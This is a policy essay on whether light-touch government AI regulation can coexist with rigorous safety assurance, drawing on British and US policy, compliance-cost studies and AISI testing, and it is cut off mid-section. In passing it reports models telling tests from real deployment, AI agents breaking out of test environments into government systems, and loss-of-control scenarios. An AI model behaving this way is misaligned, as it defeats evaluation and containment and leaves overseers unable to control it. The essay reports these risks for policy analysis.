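# Whether Light-Touch AI Regulation and Rigorous AI Safety Can Coexist in Government Strategy

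## What would it mean for light rules and rigorous safety to coexist?

Under light-touch AI regulation, a government relies on existing law, guidance and voluntary agreements, and adds few or no new legal duties for AI. Several governments that have chosen this approach also promise their citizens that advanced AI will be safe. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* combines the two in a pledge to make Britain the "safest and most innovative place" to develop and deploy AI. Whether a government can deliver both depends heavily on what "light" and "safe" mean, and politicians use each word in more than one sense.

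Under light rules, AI is still subject to existing law. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that privacy and equality law apply to AI just as they apply to older statistical methods, and that regulators mostly judge compliance after a product is in use. So an employer whose software discriminates against women has the same liability as one who discriminates without software. Light-touch governments avoid laws aimed at the technology itself. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, the strategy that had taken shape by 2022 directed existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use and left models and infrastructure alone. Sinha (2025), in *Is Australia's light-touch approach to regulating AI innovative or insufficient?*,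 describes a similar national plan in Australia, which leaves hard questions about privacy, copyright and accountability to existing laws and future reviews.

Regulatory rollback, as distinct from light-touch regulation, means repealing, delaying, narrowing or overriding rules that a government has already made or promised. In the United States, one form is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. A government can keep its rules light for years without rolling any back, and heavy rules can still be fairly heavy after a rollback.

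### From guidance to licence

Governments that want to influence AI developers have six main instruments. In ascending order of legal force they are:

1. Guidance. A government publishes principles, and nobody breaks the law merely by ignoring them. Britain's non-statutory AI principles are an example, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance* puts Japan's policy in the same family.
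2. Voluntary commitment. A company makes a public promise that no law obliges it to make or keep. Many of these promises sit in a safety framework, which is a developer's own published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.
3. Disclosure duty. The law obliges a developer to tell an authority or the public something. Incident reporting, meaning notice to an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, belongs here. The EU has such a duty for frontier models, though the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that its reach hangs on one uncertain definition.
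4. Mandatory audit. Outsiders examine the developer's systems and practices, and the developer cannot refuse. Experts advising California's governor proposed this in November 2026, with independent testing all the way from training to deployment, as reported in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).
5. Power to stop. An authority can pause training, block a release or shut a system down. The same Californian experts want an emergency version for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.
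6. Licence. A developer may not build or release a model at all without permission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, itself advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, as the think tank CSIS recalls in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The disclosure duty and everything above it normally require legislation. An authority has a statutory power when legislation gives it the right to demand access, impose a fine or stop a release.

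A slow or understaffed regulator favours the developer under a power to stop releases, because a release is lawful until an official intervenes. Under a licence, the same regulator holds the developer back, because a release is unlawful until an official agrees to it.

This order ranks instruments by legal force, which is a poor guide to their economic cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, so requiring a licence from those few might burden an economy less than a paperwork duty on every firm that uses a chatbot. Legal force is also a poor guide to how much anyone learns, because a voluntary test with deep access can reveal more than a narrow disclosure duty. A lot of confusion arises because some people call a regime light when its instruments are weak, and others when it binds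 very few companies.

### What assurance requires

Safety assurance is justified confidence, held by someone other than the developer, that a system's risks are below a stated level. A model may be safe without such assurance if its developer happened to be careful but outsiders have no good reason to believe it is safe.

Medicine approval is a familiar example of assurance. The stated standard is that a drug's benefits must outweigh its harms for the patients who will take it. The regulator has access to the relevant information, above all the trial data, and its own reviewers independently check the manufacturer's conclusions. It can act on a bad result by refusing approval or withdrawing a drug already on sale.

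If any one of these four requirements is missing, the others lose most of their value. Without a standard, reviewers can list a drug's side effects but cannot say whether there are too many. Without trial data, they have only the company's marketing claims to review. Without an independent check, the company judges its own trial. Without the power to act, the regulator may know that a drug is dangerous but be able only to report it.

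Baroness Chakrabarti put the comparison with medicines to Narayan at the Joint Committee on Human Rights, pointing out that Britain has no prior approval regime for AI. He answered that AI is much more like the internet than like a medicine, and that Britain combines government testing before release with enforcement afterwards. He has a point about standards. A medicine treats a particular illness at a particular dose, whereas the same AI model may both write software and give medical advice, so nobody can list its uses in advance. But an authority could meet the four requirements without prior approval by auditing models already on the market, provided that it could act on its findings and the harm in question was reversible.

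The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Four of them match the requirements above almost exactly: no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, no statutory power of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. On the first of these gaps, developers do have their own standards, but according to evidence summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, companies apply different thresholds and each one judges whether its own systems meet them.

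Publishing more information would only partly help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It proposes audits at four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the next uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. The two highest are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and only the top level would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company. Even a good audit becomes outdated, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their systems.

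Even the strictest law would not provide complete assurance of safety today. Bengio and colleagues report that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict risk in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go unnoticed. These findings weaken both the case for a licence based on a single test and any claim that voluntary tests have already shown a model to be safe.

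### Testing a model and regulating its maker

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Brundage and colleagues count systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

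Several governments have set up a safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI but usually cannot make or enforce rules. Britain's began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office. Its American counterpart was long called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of an institute's work is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release.

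*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set explicit limits on the institute's role from the start. It said that the institute was not a regulator, would not aim to designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The trade association techUK (2024) similarly told its members to treat the tests as early warnings and said that developers would still decide whether to release their systems.

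Testing a model and regulating its maker are separate activities, although ministers often mention testing when asked about regulation. A test produces findings about one model on one date, while regulation places duties on a company and attaches consequences to a breach. Similarly, a crash test shows buyers how a car behaves in a collision, but getting a dangerous car off the road requires further authority.

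Testing a model also misses many risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that risk also comes from a company's security, hardware and internal decisions, and that a model can cause harm without ever being released to the public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites recent incidents in which AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, broke out of test environments and got into government systems. The committee praises AISI's work but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents, or settle what happens when officials and a company disagree about a model's safety. British ministers seem to have accepted part of this. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 they tabled a clause that would give the government broad discretion to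 inspect AI companies and test their systems.

### Three claims about coexistence

People who say that light regulation and AI safety can coexist may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own defence.

The most modest claim is that light rules for everyday uses can sit beside strict rules for frontier developers. A shop's chatbot stays under consumer and equality law, while the few companies building the most capable models answer to a specialist regulator. This is the easiest claim to defend because the two sets of rules bind different people, so they don't conflict. *From Turing to Tomorrow* contains a similar proposal, for a flexible regulator that covers only the most advanced AI development. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* pairs a narrow first bill on frontier safety with better-resourced regulators for each sector. The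 boundary is hard to set, because under a one-year definition of the frontier, a model that qualified eighteen months ago no longer does, even though it can do everything it could do before. Defending this claim also means conceding that frontier developers need strict rules, which many supporters of a light touch deny.

A much bolder claim is that light rules for frontier developers can deliver assurance. On this view, a skilled government institute working with willing companies learns more and adapts faster than a regulator working from a statute. Narayan called Britain's mixture of testing before release and enforcement afterwards an appropriate starting position, and warned that static regulation may be a poor fit for a fast-moving technology. Critics reply that the mixture does not meet some of the four requirements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published when AISI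 was only a few months old, judged that the institute's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance and called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary arrangement.

Brundage and colleagues take a middle position. They want private auditors to do most of the checking, and insurers and government purchasers to supply much of the pressure, so that assurance would not rest entirely on officials. But they also want a body to police the auditors, working to government-approved standards. The reason is fairly clear from CalMatters, which quotes a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as saying that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Whether light rules can deliver assurance is an empirical question, and Narayan has more or less treated it as one. In August 2026 he indicated that Britain could tighten its rules if voluntary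 testing no longer protected the public, according to *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* (McCann, 2026).

The remaining claim, about governments rather than companies, is that one government can pursue light rules and rigorous safety together without either aim undermining the other. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people too often see trade-offs between adoption and safety where there are large overlaps, since the public will not use AI that it does not trust. In a House of Lords debate of June 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, a speaker likewise rejected the choice between regulation and innovation, but concluded that the government should stop waiting and legislate. Safety and growth may well be compatible, but that does not show that safety and light rules are.

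Some supporters of light rules would not even accept that safety and growth are compatible. A column in the Washington Examiner defends the hands-off treatment of the early internet because no regulator could have foreseen online commerce, and by that reasoning caution keeps some products from ever appearing. Bengio and colleagues describe the bind as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Compatibility is also disputed for the more practical reason that a ministry that has promised investors a light touch has some interest in not hearing that a popular model is dangerous. Only the way governments actually behave can show how much that interest matters.

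### Safe from what?

"AI safety" covers several kinds of risk, and a regulatory regime that is adequate for one can be useless for another. Three kinds of risk matter most here.

Everyday harms such as discrimination suit a light touch best, because there is usually an identifiable victim, a statute that forbids the conduct and a court that can award compensation. The harm to any one person, though serious, also does not threaten everyone else. But the protection has gaps. Chakrabarti observed that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, and Narayan could point only to equality law, particularly in employment. A government that organises its work around frontier AI can also overlook these harms. AISI's founding paper listed biased outputs among the things to test, but the second *International AI Safety Report* is narrower than the first and leaves bias out.

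Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Existing criminal law covers the attacker but does much less about the developer whose safeguards failed. If an attack kills thousands of people, punishment afterwards does little to remedy the harm. The problem is worse with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot recall them, so a power to stop a model is of little use unless it is exercised before release.

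Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas. The break-outs that MPs described in November fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but they began in test environments, where a rule about public release would not apply. Laws that take effect only after harm has occurred can do almost nothing about loss of control, and even testing before deployment may come too late.

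Governments shift between these meanings. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that British ministers were struggling to agree which risks their rules should address. In February, Narayan had welcomed a shift in international discussion from abstract long-term dangers to child safety and violence against women and girls. By the start of December, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was warning in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* about AI that builds its successors without human control. Both men were talking about AI safety, but rules that dealt fully with the harms Narayan listed could fail to address the one Burnham described.

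## Why do governments want to keep AI rules light?

Supporters of light rules argue that new laws would prevent little of the harm from AI and would cost a lot. Few of them claim that AI is harmless. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, appeared in November 2026, ten days after Democrats won both houses of the US Congress. Londoño argued that because President Trump could veto anything heavy-handed, Congress had a chance to pass light-touch regulation that met the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. So at least one writer at Cato is now arguing about what a law should contain rather than whether to have one.

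The case for light rules is much stronger against laws that bind every business using AI than against duties that bind only a few frontier developers.

### Existing laws and premature ones

The simplest argument is that most of the necessary law already exists. A scammer who clones a relative's voice with AI commits the same fraud as one who does an impression over the phone. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023) quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, as saying that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House also preferred using existing agencies to creating a new AI regulator, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

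Nabil (2025) argues in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance* that governments should regulate only the uses of AI, because the risk depends on the task. An AI system that helps run a nuclear plant could contribute to a disaster, while one that checks the same plant for scratched surfaces carries much less risk. Nabil complains that the EU's AI Act treats every AI task in the operation of critical infrastructure as high-risk.

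A regulator that oversees how AI is used rarely has authority over the company that built the model. A banking regulator can fine a bank for relying on a faulty system, but it usually has no say in how the developer trained that system or protected it from theft. Brookings calls the old abuses "low-hanging fruit" and wants AI companies to owe an enforceable duty of care as well. The threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to prevent harm, provided a court can trace the harm to one company and that company can afford the damages. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt a developer, the prospect of even larger damages gives it no further financial reason to be careful.

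Rules written early may also lock in the wrong standard. Nabil points out that the rapid spread of generative AI would have been hard to predict five years before he wrote, and he doubts that a statute listing today's risky uses will fit the risks of ten years from now.

The usual cautionary example is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several laws use it to decide which models to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using it alone. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less calculation, so a threshold soon becomes outdated. They have also moved some of the calculation from training to when the model answers a question. Compute also predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how widely people use a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry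 group, objects that such thresholds mislabel harmless systems and miss smaller models that pose real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

Legislators can avoid much of this by letting another body revise the threshold. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the European Commission has a statutory duty to update the EU's thresholds. *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026), a Colorado Politics opinion piece that favours a targeted federal law, proposes that Congress write durable principles and leave the testing methods to the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

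Flexible rules also have a drawback, because companies want to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. Cravath (2026), another law firm, criticises compute thresholds but warns that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects to a Senate bill that would let the Energy Department nationalise a frontier model if officials judged certain "adverse scenarios" likely enough. The magazine argues that fewer people will build advanced models if the government can take over any company whose product is too good. A fixed threshold with a scheduled review seems a fair compromise, because companies would know whether the rule applies to them and regulators could correct a mistaken threshold.

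Waiting to regulate also carries risks. The Instapundit blog post *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles* quotes an essay by James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute and ends with the blogger's own remark that rules written in a panic are even worse than other rules. A government that passes nothing until after a disaster is very likely to legislate in a panic. Nabil, who wants light rules, warns the Trump administration and Republican lawmakers against treating every AI law as harmful. He thinks the lack of any coherent federal approach could increase misuse and leave companies with a patchwork of state laws.

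### What regulation costs, and who pays

Many compliance costs are the same for companies of any size, so they burden small companies most. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, and up to 17% of a system's total expense. A bill of €400,000 would take 40% of a €1 million budget but only 0.02% of a €2 billion one. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that drive smaller rivals out of business. Brookings makes this point about licences, which it compares to a moat protecting the companies that already hold them.

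Two economic studies give an idea of how much regulation can reduce innovation. The first concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts what companies may do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

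Some of the missing new apps would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues use a model of supply and demand to estimate that the law reduces consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32% in the long run. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

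Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute that the GDPR caused apps to leave Google's store. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and its store lost over 116,000 apps on a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which the GDPR also covers, saw no comparable drop in its total. This seriously weakens the claim about departures. The claim about new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's removals cannot explain. Even so, the law covers any company in the world that handles EU residents' data, so the study has no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison.

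Little of this applies to frontier developers. A hobbyist whose app earns almost nothing will withdraw it to avoid a small legal bill, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will not. The study is much more relevant to the thousands of firms that build products on frontier models. If nobody can predict which of those products will succeed, requiring paperwork for all of them would probably prevent some valuable ones without anyone noticing.

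The second study, *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023), tests whether French firms hold back to stay below 50 employees. Firms with 50 or more must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The data in a 2019 draft covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank.

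The share of firms that innovate dips sharply just below 50 employees. Firms usually innovate more when their export markets grow, but those just under the threshold respond much less. From this, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules that take effect at 50 employees act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss is confined to incremental inventions, because a firm that will grow past the threshold anyway has reason to aim for a major invention.

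These percentages come from studying labour laws, so they don't directly measure the effects of AI rules. The same mechanism could apply to AI, but only where firms can stay below a threshold and still do well. California's AI safety law places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, about five to eight companies according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. A company can't compete at the frontier for long while keeping its revenue below that level. The finding about incremental inventions is also mildly reassuring, since breakthroughs, which matter most to supporters of light rules, survived in France.

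Direct estimates of the cost of frontier duties exist, but they are rough. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the strictest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need at least five extra staff for three months, outside evaluations (including a repeat after a failed first attempt), technical documentation and a quality management system. The total came to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26 FLOP, or 0.07%.

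The Future Society, which favours strict rules, divides the cost of compliance by an investment that includes buying all the chips. This makes the share smaller, although a developer can use the chips again for later models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million. Compliance would cost around 1.4% of that, treating euros and dollars as equal, which is twenty times the published share but still small. The hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The share should therefore fall over time unless evaluation costs rise just as fast.

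An American estimate supports the same conclusion. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called the figure far too low. Rinehart, who is sceptical of official estimates, asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and they estimated between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year. Even the highest estimate is well below the hours one full-time employee works in a year.

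He also examined California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which could cover 52,326 businesses. His preferred estimate of their cost over ten years is $31 billion to $49 billion. He calls all his figures "heroic", and they could be badly wrong, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to make the two rules' costs comparable. The gap between them is the best evidence that the number of companies a rule covers matters more than how demanding it sounds.

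None of these estimates includes the cost of delay. If a test holds up a release by two months while a rival goes ahead, the lost sales could far exceed the cost of the test, and fixing any problems it finds costs extra. Pethokoukis complains that Washington's informal national-security reviews can already hold up a model with little public explanation, which he calls dicey for a wealthy developer and impossible for a start-up with an open model. He is objecting to a process that lacks a transparent procedure, so avoiding legislation does not necessarily spare companies the burden, and a law that set a deadline for officials might be lighter.

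High thresholds address most of the concern about small firms, provided someone keeps the thresholds up to date. Quinn Emanuel reports that some models far smaller than the best-known ones have crossed or may cross the EU's compute threshold, and that their makers face significantly higher costs as a result.

### Rivals abroad

Governments also fear that if they regulate alone, they will lose companies, investment or access to the best products. Developers have encouraged this fear. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. The EU's industry commissioner called this blackmail. At the time Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries but not in the EU or Canada, reportedly because of their privacy rules.

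A company cannot escape a rule by moving abroad if the rule applies to everyone who sells in the market. The GDPR and the AI Act both work this way. To avoid such a rule, a developer has to stop selling there. It would lose much more revenue by leaving the EU than by leaving a middle-sized country, so Britain has more reason than the EU or the US to worry that developers will leave. But if the large markets adopt similar rules, frontier developers have few places to go.

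*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump presented his December 2025 order against state AI laws as a way to keep pace with China by replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national framework. The argument has some force if a rule slows only American developers, because a delay of a few months could matter if the two countries are close.

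But some rules would help preserve a lead. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that make up a trained model. Reaching the frontier first gains a country little if a rival can copy the result. A law requiring better security before companies train more powerful models would slow them somewhat but still leave the country further ahead than it would be otherwise. Anyone who takes the contest with China seriously should want this requirement, even if they oppose other rules, such as a long wait for permission to release a model.

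In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that the British government's policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee said that unless the government rebalanced towards opportunity, Britain would fall behind competitors and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, did not want Britain to miss a "potential AI goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", according to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024). She also feared that established technology companies would capture the regulators.

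The same report called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. The peers considered catastrophic risks less likely than everyday security threats such as cyber attacks, but did not rule them out, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). They wanted ministers to focus on different risks and promote the industry more. People who cite their warning to argue against any binding rules leave out mandatory testing, which was one of the peers' main recommendations.

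### Will research make AI safe anyway?

A more technical argument is that safety depends on discoveries that no legislature can order. For example, a law can require companies to test for deception, but they cannot do so reliably if nobody has invented a way to. The California report discusses which risk evaluations are reliable enough to base policy on. On this view, governments should fund research and let developers build better models, partly because researchers need capable systems to study.

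A legal duty can only be as good as the available methods, and progress in AI doesn't necessarily bring progress in safety. The Future Society argues that more capable models are harder to align and predict, and it allows a third more time for internal evaluation with every tenfold increase in compute. Competition for customers also affects how much of their research companies devote to safety.

Regulation can change what people invent as well as how much. Aghion and colleagues found that French labour rules pushed innovation towards labour-saving technology, as one would expect when employing people becomes more expensive. They also mention earlier work arguing that some environmental rules encourage innovation. In the same way, a duty to demonstrate safety would give developers a reason to pay for better tests. Supporters of light rules can fairly reply that a badly written duty would lock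 in today's weak tests, and that developers would then train models to pass them. That is a good reason for a law to state the required result and leave the method open, but it doesn't justify having no duty.

### Do rules make people use AI?

Some ministers and campaigners make the opposite economic argument, that good rules raise growth because people and firms adopt AI only if they trust it. Narayan, the British minister, used this argument when he denied that adoption and safety conflict. It is most plausible for businesses. A company that sells software to hospitals can't inspect the frontier model inside its product, and may hesitate to use the model if nobody else has checked it. The Future Society reports that critics of an exemption for general-purpose models had warned the EU that unpredictable models could stifle innovation among the firms that build on them.

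According to Wiblin, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. These answers concern government policy, though, and someone who wants stricter rules may still use a chatbot every day.

People's behaviour gives the trust argument less support. ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in two months, before the EU adopted its AI Act and when few people could have named any rule that protected them. But trying a free chatbot carries little risk, so it is weak evidence of whether a hospital will let AI read its scans.

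The GDPR offers a rough test of whether regulation increases use by building trust, because it was partly meant to give people more confidence in digital services. Apps became less intrusive after it took effect, although Janßen and colleagues note that this partly continued an earlier trend. If distrust had been holding people back, they should have used apps more. The Oxford critics report that downloads rose by about 16% in the year to the end of 2018, but the number of Android users was growing by roughly 12% a year, which could account for most of the rise. Average use of each new app also rose. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers launching only apps they expected many people to use, and estimate that total use falls by 30.6% in the long run. Any gain from trust was therefore too small to stand out, at least among consumers. A proper test for AI would compare how similar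 businesses adopt it with and without a safety law.

Distrust of AI may affect how people vote more than whether they use it, so a government could lose office over a technology that its voters use every day. In an NBC exit poll at the American elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). However, the question combines fears about AI with objections to data centres, and people are not always good judges of why they voted as they did.

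## How has Britain combined the two?

Since 2023, three British prime ministers have promised that advanced AI will be safe, but none has passed a law requiring frontier developers to show that it is. They left everyday uses of AI to existing regulators and funded an institute that tests frontier models with the developers' consent. This arrangement survived a change of governing party, but by the end of November 2026 it was under severe strain because the institute itself feared that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it.

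### Principles, a summit and an institute

The March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision. Ministers asked each existing regulator to apply them in its own field, so the privacy regulator, for example, would deal with AI that handles personal data. They expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but never did.

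Under this sector-based approach, nobody was responsible for frontier models, because a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, partly filled this gap in November 2023 by launching AISI on the last day of an international AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. AISI grew out of a taskforce that had spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Britain was working on "the most advanced AI protections of any country in the world". The institute would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Leading companies backed it, and Sunak committed money for the rest of the decade.

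Sunak delivered the testers and the money. But the word "protections" overstated the institute's power, since it needed the developers' consent to test their models and had no say over releases.

### Labour's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised a stricter approach, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). This form of coexistence, with strict rules for a few frontier developers and a light touch for everyone else, was the easiest to defend.

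Labour won, and in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, ministers promised to seek appropriate legislation but listed no AI bill. There was still no bill by December 2025. The LabourList article, whose author wants Britain to ban the pursuit of superintelligence (smarter-than-human AI), attributes the delay to competing priorities.

Growth was the most visible of those priorities. In January 2025 the government launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan to build up the country's AI industry and spread the technology through the economy. A month later Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, described it as a once-in-a-generation chance to end a decade of slow growth. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but also argued that the plan could succeed only if Britain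 dealt with AI's risks, since businesses will not use technology they cannot trust.

In the same speech, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with a narrower remit. Sunak's government had included bias and misinformation in the institute's list of risks, but Kyle said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as discrimination. They would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the ways AI could undermine human control.

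The institute continued to cover loss of control after "safety" was removed from its name. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risks. Regulators with legal powers now handled everyday harms, while the institute, which had no legal powers, handled the potentially catastrophic risks. The binding rules that were supposed to accompany the institute had not appeared.

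### Test before release, enforce afterwards

Narayan explained the thinking behind this arrangement in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. He said officials should start from a particular harm and ask whether existing law covers it. If it does, the relevant regulator enforces that law once the product is in use; otherwise, ministers ask Parliament to fill that one gap. Meanwhile, AISI examines the most capable models before release, helps developers reduce the risks, and talks to regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees online safety.

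Narayan could point to gaps the government had found and acted on. The Online Safety Act covered search engines, pornography sites and services where users interact with each other, so it might not have applied to chatbots outside those categories. Ministers therefore sought a power in the Crime and Policing Bill to extend the Act to such chatbots. They were also making developers criminally liable over models' ability to create child sexual abuse material.

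Narrow laws like these are fairly quick to write and easy to justify, but somebody has to notice the gap first. In 2023 a Commons committee asked for a full analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked Narayan whether the government had completed it, he replied that he had not seen any such single study. He said he was reasonably confident about the laws his own department looks after but could not speak for the rest.

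Enforcement after release also requires somebody to notice the harm. Lord Murray reminded Narayan of an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had used to identify possible benefit fraud, and which was revealed in 2024 to be discriminatory. The government learned of the problem because campaign groups challenged the system. If even a government department can miss discrimination in its own software, enforcement depends a good deal on outsiders with the time and money to investigate.

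When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could keep a dangerous system off the market, Narayan cited only the legal conditions for automated decisions made without human involvement. Three regulators had already told the committee that none of them could ban the use of a new AI product.

Enforcement can be slow even when a regulator finds a breach. Sir Desmond Swayne asked what would happen if an AI system that ran a public service was found to be processing data unlawfully. Narayan assumed that the service would move to a replacement while enforcement continued, to avoid cutting people off. That is sensible if the service pays people's benefits, but it means the unlawful system may keep running for some time.

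The bigger difficulty is that neither half of the theory provides a way to stop the release of a dangerous model. AISI may discover a danger before release but cannot block the model. Regulators can punish a company, but only after release and only for breaking a law they already enforce. If AISI found a model unusually good at helping people plan cyber attacks, selling it might not break any rule on privacy, equality or online safety, so the company would decide whether to sell it.

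Narayan answered that cooperation works. He told the committee that AISI's access to unreleased models was unmatched in the world, and that he had seen no reason to think a statutory footing would improve it. This is a serious argument, since developers may well share more with scientists who cannot fine them. But good access now is weak evidence that developers will still grant it when a test result might cost them billions in delayed sales.

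### What can the AI Growth Lab relax?

Narayan also wanted regulation that adapts as the technology changes, and he gave two initiatives as examples. One is the AI Growth Lab, a planned "sandbox", or controlled setting, in which companies could try new uses of AI while officials set aside some of the usual rules. The lab would cover the whole economy, unlike the sandboxes that individual regulators already run for their own sectors.

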